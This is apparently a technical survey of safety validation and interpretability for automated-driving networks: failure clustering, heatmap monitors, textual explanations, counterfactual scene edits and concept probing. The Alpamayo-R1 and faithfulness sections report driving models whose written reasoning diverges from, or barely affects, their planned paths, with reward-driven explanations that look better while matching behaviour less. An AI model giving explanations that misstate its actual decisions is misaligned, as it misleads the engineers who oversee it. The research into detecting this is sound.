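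HUDD also selects images for retraining. Engineers collect new, unlabelled images, and HUDD assigns each one to the cluster that contains the most similar failure. This assigns even images that the network handles correctly, so HUDD selects only the closest images, up to a quota for each cluster. In the experiments, a cluster with 100 failures received about 30 new images. Engineers label only the selected images. HUDD then duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are equally large, and training continues on the old and new images.

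### Do the images in a cluster share a cause?

Four of the six networks come from IEE, a supplier of in-car sensors. They estimate gaze direction and head pose, detect closed eyes and locate points on the face. A fifth detects eyeglasses, and only the sixth, which recognises traffic signs, uses images of the road. None of them steers or plans, so the results apply to most driving functions only by analogy.

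HUDD produced 14 to 20 clusters for five of the networks and 71 for the one that locates points on the face. An engineer who views five images per cluster therefore sees between 1.5% and 23% of the failures. To test whether these clusters had a common cause, Fahmy and colleagues used the settings of the simulators that had generated most of the images, such as the head angle and the opening of the eye. For a setting $p$ and a cluster $C$, they computed the reduction in variance

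$$RR_C(p)=1-\frac{\text{variance of } p \text{ in } C}{\text{variance of } p \text{ among all failures}}.$$

A cluster counted as explained if a setting expected to cause errors varied at least 50% less within the cluster than among all failures, and its average in the cluster was close to a value considered risky. 87% of HUDD's gaze clusters, 88% of its head pose clusters and 57% of its closed-eye clusters met both conditions.

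The second condition is lenient. The borders between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, and an average within 11.25 degrees of a border counts as close, so half of all possible angles qualify. However, the test can detect only causes that somebody had already listed. The two head pose clusters that failed it showed faces with visible white teeth, which did not occur in the training images. Validation is supposed to find unexpected causes like this one, but these clusters count as misses in the score. The traffic sign photographs have no simulator settings, so the experiment provides no comparable evidence for the traffic sign network, the only one that processes images of the road.

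### Clustering without access to the network

Computing heatmaps for internal layers requires access to the network, which a manufacturer that buys a finished component may not have. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues also point out in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) that only a small share of a layer's neurons may matter for a given error, so thousands of tiny differences between the other neurons can distort HUDD's distances.

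Their alternative, SAFE, passes each failing image through VGG-16, a separate network already trained on many everyday photographs. VGG-16 represents the image's appearance as 512 numbers, which principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces to 256. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then finds regions where many images lie close together. It can find clusters of any shape and sets isolated images aside as noise.

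The only information SAFE uses about the tested network is the list of images the network got wrong. Its clusters therefore contain images that look alike, whether or not the network processed them in the same way. These clusters were still at least about as good as HUDD's. By the same test, the median share of explained clusters was 86% for gaze, 100% for closed eyes and 90% for head pose. SAFE's clusters also covered more of the risky values than HUDD's, for example 80% against 60% for head pose. SAFE needed about 3 minutes and 74 MB of memory to describe the new images for the gaze network, while HUDD needed 65 minutes and 79 GB.

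The table shows each network's accuracy, in per cent, before and after retraining. The baseline uses the same number of newly labelled images, chosen at random, and the table gives the better of two versions.

| Network | Before | Baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95 | 95.80 | 96.23 | 96.74 |
| Closed eyes | 88.03 | 92.33 | 94.41 | 96.29 |
| Head pose | 44.07 | 66.73 | 68.13 | 69.58 |
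| Points on the face | 44.99 | 73.83 | 75.23 | 79.17 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12 | 96.67 | 97.04 | 97.14 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65 | 92.73 | 93.03 | 93.47 |

HUDD raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but it beat random selection by only 0.3 to 2.1 points. SAFE beat random selection by 0.5 to 5.3 points. The head pose and face networks probably improved mostly because they had trained on only six simulated faces and the new images added two more.

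Even these leads may be slightly too large, because the accuracies come from the same test set whose failures guided HUDD and SAFE in selecting images, while the baselines did not use those failures. SAFE leaves out new images that resemble no failure in the test set, on the assumption that the test set represents the real world. An engineer who wanted to present the new accuracy as safety evidence would need a second test set that was not used to select images.

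### Were the heatmaps needed?

HUDD and SAFE describe images differently and also cluster the descriptions differently, so comparing the two does not show which change mattered. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) separated these choices by combining eleven ways to describe an image, three ways to condense the description (including leaving it unchanged) and three clustering algorithms into 99 pipelines. Two of the eleven descriptions were HUDD's internal heatmaps and ordinary heatmaps of the input image. Most of the others came from networks like VGG-16.

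Four of the six tested networks again monitored the inside of the car, but two belonged to driving functions. One predicts the steering angle from a dashboard camera, and the other locates nearby cars. To know the true cause of each failure, Attaoui and colleagues took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them so that it failed, for example by adding blur or noise or by drawing a mask over a driver's mouth. They then measured each cluster's purity, which is the largest share of its images that have the same injected cause. They also measured coverage, which is the share of causes for which at least one cluster reached a purity of 90%.

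The recommended pipeline combines VGG-16, DBSCAN and UMAP, which condenses each image's description to two numbers while keeping similar images close together. It averaged 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage. The best heatmap pipeline, which combined HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN, covered 76.7% of the causes. For the steering network, coverage was 100% with VGG-16 and 75% with HUDD's heatmaps. Both pipelines found every cause for the network that locates cars.

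Attaoui and colleagues suspect that heatmaps do badly when a fault affects every pixel. For example, two blurred faces with shadows in different places can get different heatmaps even though blur caused both failures. Such faults (noise, blur, darkness and rescaling) account for 24 of the 29 combinations of network and injected cause, including all those for the two driving networks. Heatmaps might have done better on local faults, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

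The gap was smaller for failures that occurred before anyone altered the images. For three of the in-cabin networks, simulator settings indicated the likely causes of these failures. On those networks, HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN gave the purest clusters of all 99 pipelines, with 92% purity compared with 87% for the recommended pipeline. But they covered 91% of the causes, while the recommended pipeline covered all of them. Attaoui and colleagues consider coverage more important in a safety-critical system. On this evidence, an engineer can group failures without heatmaps, although heatmaps may sometimes separate causes more cleanly.

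Rare causes remain a problem for every pipeline. When a cause accounted for less than 18% of the failing images, the recommended pipeline covered it in 85% of cases, but no pipeline did well when the share was below 5%. A cause that is missing from the test set, such as snow that nobody recorded, cannot form a cluster, however dangerous it is for the network.

HUDD, SAFE and the comparison all come from one research group at the University of Luxembourg and its partner IEE. An independent replication on path planners or pedestrian detectors would therefore add more than another variant of the pipeline would.

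### From clusters to rules about scenes

In all of these pipelines, a program forms the clusters and a person then identifies the cause. Attaoui and colleagues tested the human step in the SAFE experiments with 19 doctoral students, who saw images from a cluster and picked the shared characteristic from a list. With five images, 89% of the answers were correct. With fifteen, 74% were correct, though the difference could be due to chance. The task is harder in practice because an engineer has no list to choose from.

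A characteristic shared by the images in a cluster may also not be the cause of the failures. Suppose every face in a cluster is turned to the right, so that one eye is hidden. The network may fail because it needs both eyes to be visible, or because the training set contained few faces at that angle. An engineer could distinguish the two explanations by covering one eye on faces that look straight ahead and checking whether the network fails.

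SEDE, a later tool from the same group (Attaoui and colleagues), uses rules to describe each of HUDD's clusters of real photographs. For each cluster, an evolutionary algorithm tries many simulator settings, keeps those that produce the images most similar to the cluster's photographs, and varies them further. A rule learner called PART then derives rules about the settings, such as "head turned more than 50 degrees to the right and light coming from the left" (the number is invented). An engineer can compare these rules with the conditions in which the system has to work, or use them to generate more test images.

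Such a rule describes the scenes in which the network fails, not how the network reaches its outputs, so it cannot serve as a surrogate as rules that reproduce a network's decisions can. It is also limited to what the simulator can vary. Some of HUDD's closed-eye clusters contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes, but the simulator had no setting for these, so no rule based on its settings could have described that cause directly.

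Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe failures of a whole simulated vehicle instead. They use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Their method searches for expressions that describe how a scene leads to a failure, and it favours failures that are likely to occur. They demonstrated it on a left turn across oncoming traffic and on a crosswalk with a pedestrian. An expression for the crosswalk might look like this, again with invented numbers:

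$$\square_{[0,2]}(v<0.5)\;\wedge\;\lozenge_{[2,4]}(v>2).$$

The expression means the pedestrian's speed $v$ stays below 0.5 m/s for the first two seconds and exceeds 2 m/s at some point in the next two. A SEDE rule describes a single image, so it cannot express this sequence. The search can also find failures that nobody has recorded, as long as the simulator can produce them. However, the expression does not show whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault, whereas a cluster from HUDD or SAFE always belongs to one known network.

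### Unusual heatmaps as a warning

Clustering takes place before the car is on the road, but a monitor in a moving car has to react to conditions that no test contained. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) computes heatmaps while a simulated car drives and treats an unusual heatmap as a sign of unexpected conditions. The paper calls these heatmaps attention maps, but they come from explanation methods and are not attention weights inside the network.

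ThirdEye turns each heatmap into a single score. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes two ways of doing so. The simpler one averages the pixels. The other uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. An autoencoder that has seen only heatmaps from normal driving should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. If $h$ is the current heatmap, $\hat h$ its reconstruction and $m$ the number of pixels, the score could be

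$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(h_j-\hat h_j)^2,$$

and the monitor gives a warning when $s$ exceeds a threshold. Neither version needs examples of failures. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor, applies the same idea to the camera images themselves.

Stocco and colleagues caused failures in simulation with bad weather and lighting, and with mutation testing, which deliberately introduces small faults. ThirdEye predicted 98% of the misbehaviours, up to three seconds in advance, and outperformed a leading earlier predictor.

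A detection rate is only informative together with the false alarm rate, since a monitor that always gave a warning would detect every failure. Suppose a monitor computes a score every second and wrongly gives a warning in 1% of those seconds, or 36 times per hour. If the car would fail once in 100 hours, the monitor would give about 3,600 false alarms for each real failure, and a driver would soon ignore them. Failures are much more common in an experiment that injects them, so the same monitor looks far more useful there than it would on the road.

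There is some evidence that heatmaps contain information a monitor cannot easily get from the camera image. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a second network learned to predict PilotNet's steering error. It was better at predicting the error, and at detecting errors above five degrees, when it received heatmaps instead of images. Unlike ThirdEye, this predictor learned from examples of PilotNet's errors.

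ThirdEye's score measures how unusual a heatmap is, not whether the network is right. If a pedestrian detector has always relied on zebra crossings, a heatmap centred on a crossing is normal for it. Such a monitor would probably give no warning when the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing.

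## Written explanations and tests with edited scenes

A heatmap that highlights a zebra crossing doesn't show whether the car slowed down for the crossing, for a pedestrian on it or for the vehicle behind it. A sentence such as "slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross" would give the reason, if it accurately described the network's decision. Some driving models now generate such a sentence for every path they plan. To test whether these sentences are accurate, researchers have changed either the sentence or the scene and measured how far the planned path moved.

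### Explanations learned from onlookers

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations of driving to train one of the first such systems, which they describe in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. Their dataset, BDD-X, contains almost 7,000 dashcam videos, with 77 hours of driving and about 26,000 actions. Paid annotators imagined themselves as driving instructors and entered what the driver did in one box and why in another. For example, one wrote that the car was moving into the left lane, and gave as the reason that the school bus ahead was stopping.

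The system has two networks. A controller takes the last four video frames and the car's motion, computes attention weights for 240 image regions, and predicts the acceleration and the change of course. An explanation generator then uses these predictions and image features to generate a description and a reason, word by word.

Kim and colleagues tried two ways of tying the generator to the controller. In "strong" alignment, the generator receives only image features that the controller's attention has already weighted. In "weak" alignment, it computes its own attention weights, but training adds a penalty when these differ from the controller's:

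$$L_a=\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_i\alpha^c_{t,i}\bigl(\log\alpha^c_{t,i}-\log\alpha^e_{t,i}\bigr).$$

Here $\alpha^c_{t,i}$ is the controller's weight for region $i$ at time $t$, $\alpha^e_{t,i}$ is the generator's, and $\lambda_a$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two maps are identical and becomes large when the generator gives little weight to a region that the controller weights heavily. For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained a version without alignment, whose output they called rationalization because it justifies the driving without regard to the controller's attention.

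In one scene, the controller's attention fell on the vehicle ahead, and the aligned versions generated the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly. The unaligned version generated the explanation that the car was turning right. But the difference was small over 250 video intervals. At least two of three human judges accepted 66.0% of the explanations with weak alignment, 64.0% without alignment and 62.4% with strong alignment. Weak alignment beat no alignment by five intervals, which could easily be chance.

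These ratings also do not measure faithfulness, because the judges decided whether an explanation fitted the driving in the video and could not know what the controller had used. The training data has the same limitation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' explanations are onlookers' rationalizations, and that nobody can collect a true record of a controller's reasons. The generator therefore learns what an onlooker would write about a scene and manoeuvre. Alignment restricts it to regions that the controller weights heavily, but in Kim and Canny's earlier experiments most such regions had no real effect on the steering.

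In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the controller itself to concentrate its attention on fewer regions. This brought the aligned explanations closer to the human ones, but it raised the controller's average acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s². Kim and colleagues froze the controller before they trained the explanation generator, so neither the alignment nor the generated sentences could affect the driving.

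### Reasoning that comes before the path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 reverses this order. It is a vision-language-action model, and it generates its reasoning first. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes each example as one long sequence,

$$[\text{camera images},\ \text{past motion},\ \text{reasoning},\ \text{path}],$$

in which every part can depend on the parts before it. The path consists of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. On a powerful graphics card the whole computation takes 99 milliseconds, of which the reasoning takes 70.

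The explanations in NVIDIA's Chain of Causation training dataset follow stricter rules than those in earlier datasets, where phrases such as "should be cautious" were common. The dataset has 700,000 video segments. For each one, the annotator picks a driving decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, from a fixed list and names only the causes that led to it. Annotators identify these causes from the two seconds before the decision, so they can't cite an event that was not yet in the model's input. A large vision-language model produced most of the labels, and people verified roughly a tenth.

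Training the model to imitate these examples left many mismatches between its explanations and its planned paths. At one stop sign, the text described stopping and then accelerating, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. For the consistency reward, a program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking or steering left, and extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text. The reward is 1 if the two agree in both speed and steering and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't interpret the text.

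The table shows the effect on a small, half-billion-parameter version of the model. A separate AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference explanation. The path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
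| With rewards for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With rewards for reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Rewarding only good reasoning made the written explanations much better, but they matched the model's path less well. An engineer who read only the explanations would have thought the model had become easier to check.

Part of the rise to 0.85 may come from text that suits the matching program, because NVIDIA rewarded the same kind of agreement that it then measured. More importantly, the score ignores the cause of the manoeuvre. If the car brakes for a red light and the text gives a pedestrian as the reason, the score is still 1. The text and path can also agree because both are based on the images. The component that generates the path receives the stored activations for the images as well as those for the reasoning, so it can plan a sensible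 path without using the text.

The best argument that the reasoning matters is that training with it improves the driving. In difficult scenes, a model trained with reasoning had an error of 0.868 m, compared with 0.994 m for a model of the same size trained on paths alone (measured on the best of six sampled paths). However, the benefit could arise during training. Learning to name the causes of a manoeuvre may lead the network to represent pedestrians and traffic lights better, which would help even if the finished model's sentences had no influence on its paths. Separating the two explanations requires changing the sentence after training.

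### Does the path depend on the words?

A stated reason is faithful if the path depends on its content and it names the causes that produced the path. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested the first condition by building a large set of driving questions with written reasoning and comparing models given different kinds of information. Removing data on the car's own motion and the navigation command lowered planning scores a lot, while removing the reasoning made little difference. The study proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and plays no part in causing the plan.

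In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison involves separately trained models, so it shows whether learning to reason improves planning but not whether a particular model's path depends on what its text says. They instead took four trained models, edited the text each had generated for a scene, and had the model plan again with everything else unchanged.

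Some edits reversed the decision. A sentence about stopping for a pedestrian in the crosswalk became one about a clear path and no need to stop. Others inserted a decision from a different scene, replaced the text with meaningless symbols of the same length, or deleted it. Since a model may react to any new wording, Manalu and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase each text without changing its meaning. They subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edit:

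$$\Delta_T(s)=D\bigl(a_T(s),a_{\text{self}}(s)\bigr)-D\bigl(a_{\text{para}}(s),a_{\text{self}}(s)\bigr).$$

For scene $s$, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned with the model's own text, $a_T$ is the path with the edited text, and $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path with the paraphrase. $D$ is a distance between two paths. If reversing the sentence moves the path by 0.5 m and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.4 m (invented numbers), only 0.1 m is due to the change in meaning.

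Changing the meaning of the written reasoning had small effects compared with blanking the cameras, across benchmarks and model designs. Blanking the cameras is a drastic standard, since a model could use its reasoning and still depend far more on its images. But several edits changed the text from stopping to driving on, and a path that followed the text should then have changed by many metres.

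If the planned path stays much the same however the text changes, the text can't be the reason for the path. At best, it describes causes that affected the path in some other way. This holds even when ignoring the text is safer, as when a sentence contradicts the cameras and following it would mean hitting a pedestrian.

The choice of models matters too. The version of Alpamayo-R1 in this experiment had learned only by imitation, without the consistency reward. Its successor Alpamayo-1.5, also among the four models, had received reinforcement learning, so missing rewards are unlikely to fully explain the result. In a third model, ORION, the planner receives a list of numbers computed inside the language model instead of the text, so the words have less chance to affect the plan.

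In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can name the right causes. They divide the objects in a scene into three kinds. A green light at a junction is active because it causes the car to proceed. A pedestrian waiting beside the road is dormant because one step would make them relevant. A parked car that cannot affect the manoeuvre is a distractor. They used 850 nuScenes scenes to derive 7,285 questions, such as what would change if an object were absent, and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes.

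The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across models, the accuracy of the answers was uncorrelated with the accuracy of the paths. When the question described an altered scene, most models either overreacted or kept the path for the original scene. With only 13 models, only a strong correlation would have been distinguishable from chance, and AI models helped produce the reference paths. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that a model that gives sensible answers about causes also uses them in planning.

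### Searching for a change that flips the decision

Editing the scene tests the network without relying on a written explanation. The engineer changes something that the network should or shouldn't depend on and checks the output. For example, the engineer can search for the smallest change that flips a decision, such as from "stop" to "move forward", and then judge whether that change should matter.

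An image contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so an unrestricted search for a change that flips the decision usually finds an adversarial example, a pattern too faint for people to notice. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent, because the same search produces both. A flipped decision is informative only if a person can name what changed in the image.

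Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, therefore search among images that a second network can generate. This generator $G$ takes a map $S$ that assigns every pixel to a category, such as road, car or traffic light, and a code $z_c$ that describes the appearance of each category $c$. STEEX keeps the map fixed and looks for the codes that minimise

$$L\bigl(M(G(S,z)),y\bigr)+\lambda\sum_c\lVert z_c-z^I_c\rVert_2^2,$$

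where $M$ is the network under test, $y$ is the opposite decision and $z^I$ contains the codes of the original image. The first term is small when $M$ gives decision $y$, and the second keeps the new scene close to the original, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The search starts from the original codes and takes 100 small steps in the direction that lowers the total.

Jacob and colleagues tested a network that decides from one image whether a car may move forward. Their search for image edits that would change the network's decision flipped more than 99.5% of decisions, often by changing the colour of a traffic light or switching a leading car's brake lights on or off. An engineer can also restrict the edits to one category. When only traffic lights could change, a green light was enough to make the network choose "move forward" even though a stopped car still blocked the way. When only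 buildings could change, red or green gleams on the façades flipped the decision. Engineers can act on both faults, but the paper illustrates them with individual scenes, so it does not establish how common they are.

The fixed map is a serious restriction, because STEEX can repaint a car but can't move it. In *OCTET* (2023), Zemni, Chen and colleagues use a generator that builds the scene from 40 "blobs", most of which correspond to an object or a part of the scene. Blob $k$ has five numbers $\phi_k$ for its position, size, shape and angle, and a code $\psi_k$ for its appearance. OCTET minimises the same kind of total, but measures the distance from the original as

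$$\sum_{k=1}^{40}\lVert\phi_k-\phi_k^q\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_k-\psi_k^q\rVert_1,$$

where $q$ marks the original scene. This distance adds up absolute changes instead of squared ones. With squares, ten changes of 0.1 cost only a tenth as much as one change of 1, so the search would tend to alter everything slightly. With absolute values they cost the same, which makes it easier for the search to leave most objects alone.

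Before the search begins, OCTET has to find blobs that reproduce the original photograph. An encoder produces a first estimate, and an optimisation then improves it until the copy looks like the photograph and produces similar activations in the network under test. The search showed that the network's decisions depended on position as well as appearance. Moving the leading car closer could change "forward" or "stop" decisions, and adding a double line could remove the option of turning left.

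Zemni and colleagues also tested whether these edited scenes help people. They trained a network to decide whether the car could turn right and deliberately gave it a fault that made vehicles on the left affect its answer too. Twenty participants saw images, decisions and edited scenes, while another twenty saw only the images and decisions. On new images, the first group predicted the network's output correctly 70% of the time and the second 52.5%. When asked to describe the network, 65% of the first group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the second group did. This is unusually direct evidence that an interpretability method can expose a fault, although about a third of the people who saw the edited scenes missed it. The study doesn't show that edited scenes work better than heatmaps, because the second group had no explanations.

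Both searches need access to the network's gradients. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested a method that needs only the outputs. On the same type of decision, it succeeded in 81.8% of cases, but it altered most of the image, so the edited scenes explain little. A planner outputs a path, which has no opposite for a search to aim for, but an engineer can still make a fixed edit to the scene and measure how far the path moves.

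### Removing one object at a time

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this with Alpamayo 1, a reasoning model from the same NVIDIA family. For each of 210 nuScenes scenes, they chose the front-camera image with the most detected objects. One program located the objects, a second traced their outlines, and Google's Gemini image editor removed them one at a time, filling each gap with plausible background. This produced 3,062 edited images, about 15 per scene.

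Alpamayo 1 generates several random samples of the future path, so Panda and colleagues averaged them into a mean path $\bar p$ with $T$ points. For each removed object, they computed the average deviation (AD) and the final deviation (FD) between the mean paths for the edited and the original image:

$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\bar p_t^{\text{edit}}-\bar p_t^{\text{orig}}\rVert_2,\qquad
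\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\bar p_T^{\text{edit}}-\bar p_T^{\text{orig}}\rVert_2.$$

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light and its planned path keeps it stationary. When the light is removed from the scene, the planned path puts the car 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0 m ahead at three successive points (invented numbers). AD is then about 1.7 m and FD is 3.0 m. Neither measure requires the human driver's path, because the aim is to find out what the model responds to, whether or not the response is correct.

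| Removed object | Number | Mean AD | Mean FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 m | 1.889 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 m | 1.454 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 m | 1.419 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 m | 1.399 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 m | 1.318 m |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 m | 1.022 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 m | 0.984 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 m | 0.759 m |

Larger objects tended to matter more, which explains the results for buses and trucks. Traffic lights had a greater average effect than people or cars, although they take up little of the image. Removing a red light moved the predicted path by 0.758 m on average, compared with 0.229 m for a green one. A model that stops for red lights would be expected to show this difference, but the colour was clear for only 119 of the 531 lights. Panda and colleagues also suggest that a car waiting at a red light has a narrow range of likely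 paths, so removing an object shifts the prediction more. Removing a parked car from the same scenes would help to decide between these explanations. If that moved the path just as far, the shift would be due more to the waiting than to the light.

AD varied widely around the averages. For half of the traffic lights, it was between 0.07 and 0.62 m, but the largest value was 4.5 m. Fire hydrants came second, which is another reason to be suspicious of small differences between classes, especially when a class has only 17 members.

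Results for individual objects were much less stable. Panda and colleagues ran the experiment with three random seeds, the starting values for the model's random sampling, and ranked the objects in each scene by AD. Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank, and 39.7% of top-three objects stayed in the top three. With about 15 objects per scene, a random ranking would keep a top-three object in the top three about a fifth of the time from one run to another, so the ranks contain some information. But an engineer who used a single run to identify the three most influential objects would usually get a different set from the next run.

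Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely depends on a single object. A pedestrian on the crossing and two red lights are each a reason to stop, so removing any one of them changes little. Kim and Canny's method of blacking out one region at a time has the same weakness. Redundancy alone would not change the ranks between seeds, though, because the images were the same in every run. It probably makes many of the deviations so small that random sampling decides their order. A useful control would be to plan twice for the same unedited image with different seeds and compute AD between the two results. An object with a deviation below that level could not be distinguished from one with no effect.

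Some rankings looked clearly wrong. In one scene a tennis racket came first, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping in front of the car. In 49.3% of cases, removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the one the human driver took. Panda and colleagues read this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but the rate would be about the same if most edits pushed the path in a random direction.

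The test conditions may have contributed to these oddities. Panda and colleagues replaced the input from every camera except the front one with zeros, and gave the model a single still image instead of a short sequence. This made the edits manageable, since nobody had to remove the same pedestrian from several views and frames. But it also left the model without direct information about movement, which is the best way to tell whether somebody is leaving the road or entering it. The rankings were therefore obtained with most of Alpamayo 1's input missing, and they may not hold when the model drives normally.

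Panda and colleagues also measured how each removal changed the model's activations at the point where the language part feeds into the part that generates the path. They classed this change, and the change in the path's accuracy, as large or small depending on whether it was above or below its median. Both were large in 33.0% of cases and both were small in 33.1%. In 16.9% the activation change was large and the accuracy change was small, and in another 16.9% it was the other way round. Splitting at the medians forces these shares into matching pairs, and unrelated quantities would have given 25% each, so the two changes are related, but only loosely.

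Panda and colleagues infer from the last group that some influence bypasses the handover point. That would fit the design in *Alpamayo-R1*, where the path generator receives activations from the whole sequence. A monitor placed only at the handover point would therefore miss some of the influences on the car's path.

### What an edited scene can show

When a car slows down near a pedestrian, a heatmap can highlight the pedestrian and a written explanation can name them, but both describe a single run of the network. Running the network again with the pedestrian removed from the scene provides a comparison. If the car no longer slows down, the pedestrian's presence made a difference in that scene, and the deviation between the two runs measures that difference in metres. This result does not depend on how the network works internally, which is why researchers also use image edits to test learned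 features. NVIDIA's engineers made a cruder comparison by shifting parts of PilotNet's images sideways.

Comparing the original scene with an edited one can also test a written explanation. Manalu and colleagues removed the object that a model's reasoning had named as the cause of its manoeuvre, then let the model generate new reasoning and a new path. If both change sensibly, the original explanation has passed the test. If the removed object was a pedestrian and the new text no longer mentions one, but the car still brakes at the same spot, the pedestrian was not needed for the braking. If the car stops braking but the text still names the pedestrian, the text does not match the edited scene. Manalu and colleagues concluded from these tests and the edits to the text that reasoning and driving are only weakly connected in current models.

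These tests assume that the edit changed only what the engineer meant to change. Removing a car can leave behind its shadow, its reflection in a wet road or the red glow of its tail lights. The network may then respond to these traces, and the engineer will underestimate the effect of the car. This is a practical concern because STEEX found that a red gleam on a building was enough to change a decision. An unnatural texture in the filled area can cause the opposite error. It can move the path by itself, and the engineer will attribute the shift to the missing object.

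Manalu and colleagues took more precautions than most. They removed each object from every frame and camera view where it was visible, corrected the outlines by hand, and had five people rate the results of three removal tools. The best tool, which also erases shadows and reflections, scored 4.61 out of 5, and the others scored 3.65 and 3.40. They then discarded every scene with visible traces or damage, which left between 104 and 164 removed objects for each of the three models in this part of the study. This screening may distort the sample, because a large vehicle close to the camera is hard to erase cleanly and is also the kind of object a planner most needs to take into account.

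Human ratings can't fully rule out artefacts, because adversarial examples show that a network may react strongly to patterns people don't notice. An engineer can measure part of this problem by using the same tool to erase and refill an empty patch of road about as large as the object. For STEEX and OCTET, the engineer can instead pass the photograph through the generator without changing any codes, since the copy already differs slightly from the original. If these control edits move the planned path by 0.3 m, a 0.4 m shift after removing a pedestrian is weak evidence that the pedestrian influenced the path, while a 4 m shift is strong evidence.

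## Locating named concepts inside perception networks

Supervised concept analysis adds an output for a named concept, such as an arm, to a finished detector by training a small model on the activations inside the network. People choose the concepts in advance and label examples of them. Most detectors output only a few classes, such as person, car and bicycle, so they have no arm output with which an engineer could test a rule such as "an arm belongs to a person" on thousands of images. Covering a pedestrian's arm in a photograph can show whether a detector's output depends on that arm, but not whether the detector has a general representation of arms, which the test requires.

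### From labelled images to a direction

An engineer who wants to locate "arm" collects images in which people have marked the arms, runs the trained network on them and records the activations of one layer. Without changing the network, the engineer then trains a linear model to separate the activations that come from arms from the rest. The linear model's weights form a vector, which is the concept's direction. The further the activations lie along this direction, the higher the linear model's score for "arm".

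Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, trained such a model to work at every position in the image, so that it also shows where the concept is. Let $A_k(p)$ be the activation of filter $k$ at position $p$. In the version that Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, adapted to body parts, the score for concept $c$ is

$$M_c(p)=\sigma\Bigl(b_c+\sum_k w_{c,k}\,A_k(p)\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

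where the weights $w_{c,k}$ form the concept's direction and $b_c$ is a constant. Take three filters with activations 2, 0 and 1, weights 1.5, −1 and −0.5, and $b_c=-1.5$ (invented numbers). The sum is 1.0 and the score is 0.73. The scores of all positions form a coarse mask, which the method enlarges to the size of the image. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts need several filters and that one filter often helps to encode several concepts, so a search for a single "arm filter" would usually fail.

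To measure the quality of the masks, both studies divide the area where the predicted and labelled regions overlap by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum_i |M_i\cap \hat M_i|}{\sum_i |M_i\cup \hat M_i|}.$$

Here $M_i$ is the labelled region in image $i$ and $\hat M_i$ is the region where the score exceeds 0.5. With the original settings, Net2Vec averaged less than 0.05 on parts of objects, a value that a model can reach by marking every pixel as "arm". Schwalbe's changes to the training procedure produced masks that clearly followed the body parts.

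A good mask shows that a layer contains enough information to locate arms. Whether the output depends on this information is a separate matter. TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, is a method for examining this that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. It trains a linear classifier on the activations of whole images with and without the concept, and uses the vector $v_c$ perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Then it computes how fast the output changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

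$$S_c(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_c)-h(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h(f_l(x))\cdot v_c.$$

The function $f_l$ gives the activations of layer $l$ for image $x$, and $h$ turns them into the output, such as a pedestrian score. If the gradient is $(0.6,-0.2)$ and the concept direction is $(0.8,0.6)$, their dot product is $S_c(x)=0.48-0.12=0.36$, so strengthening the concept raises the output. The TCAV score is the share of images for which $S_c(x)$ is positive.

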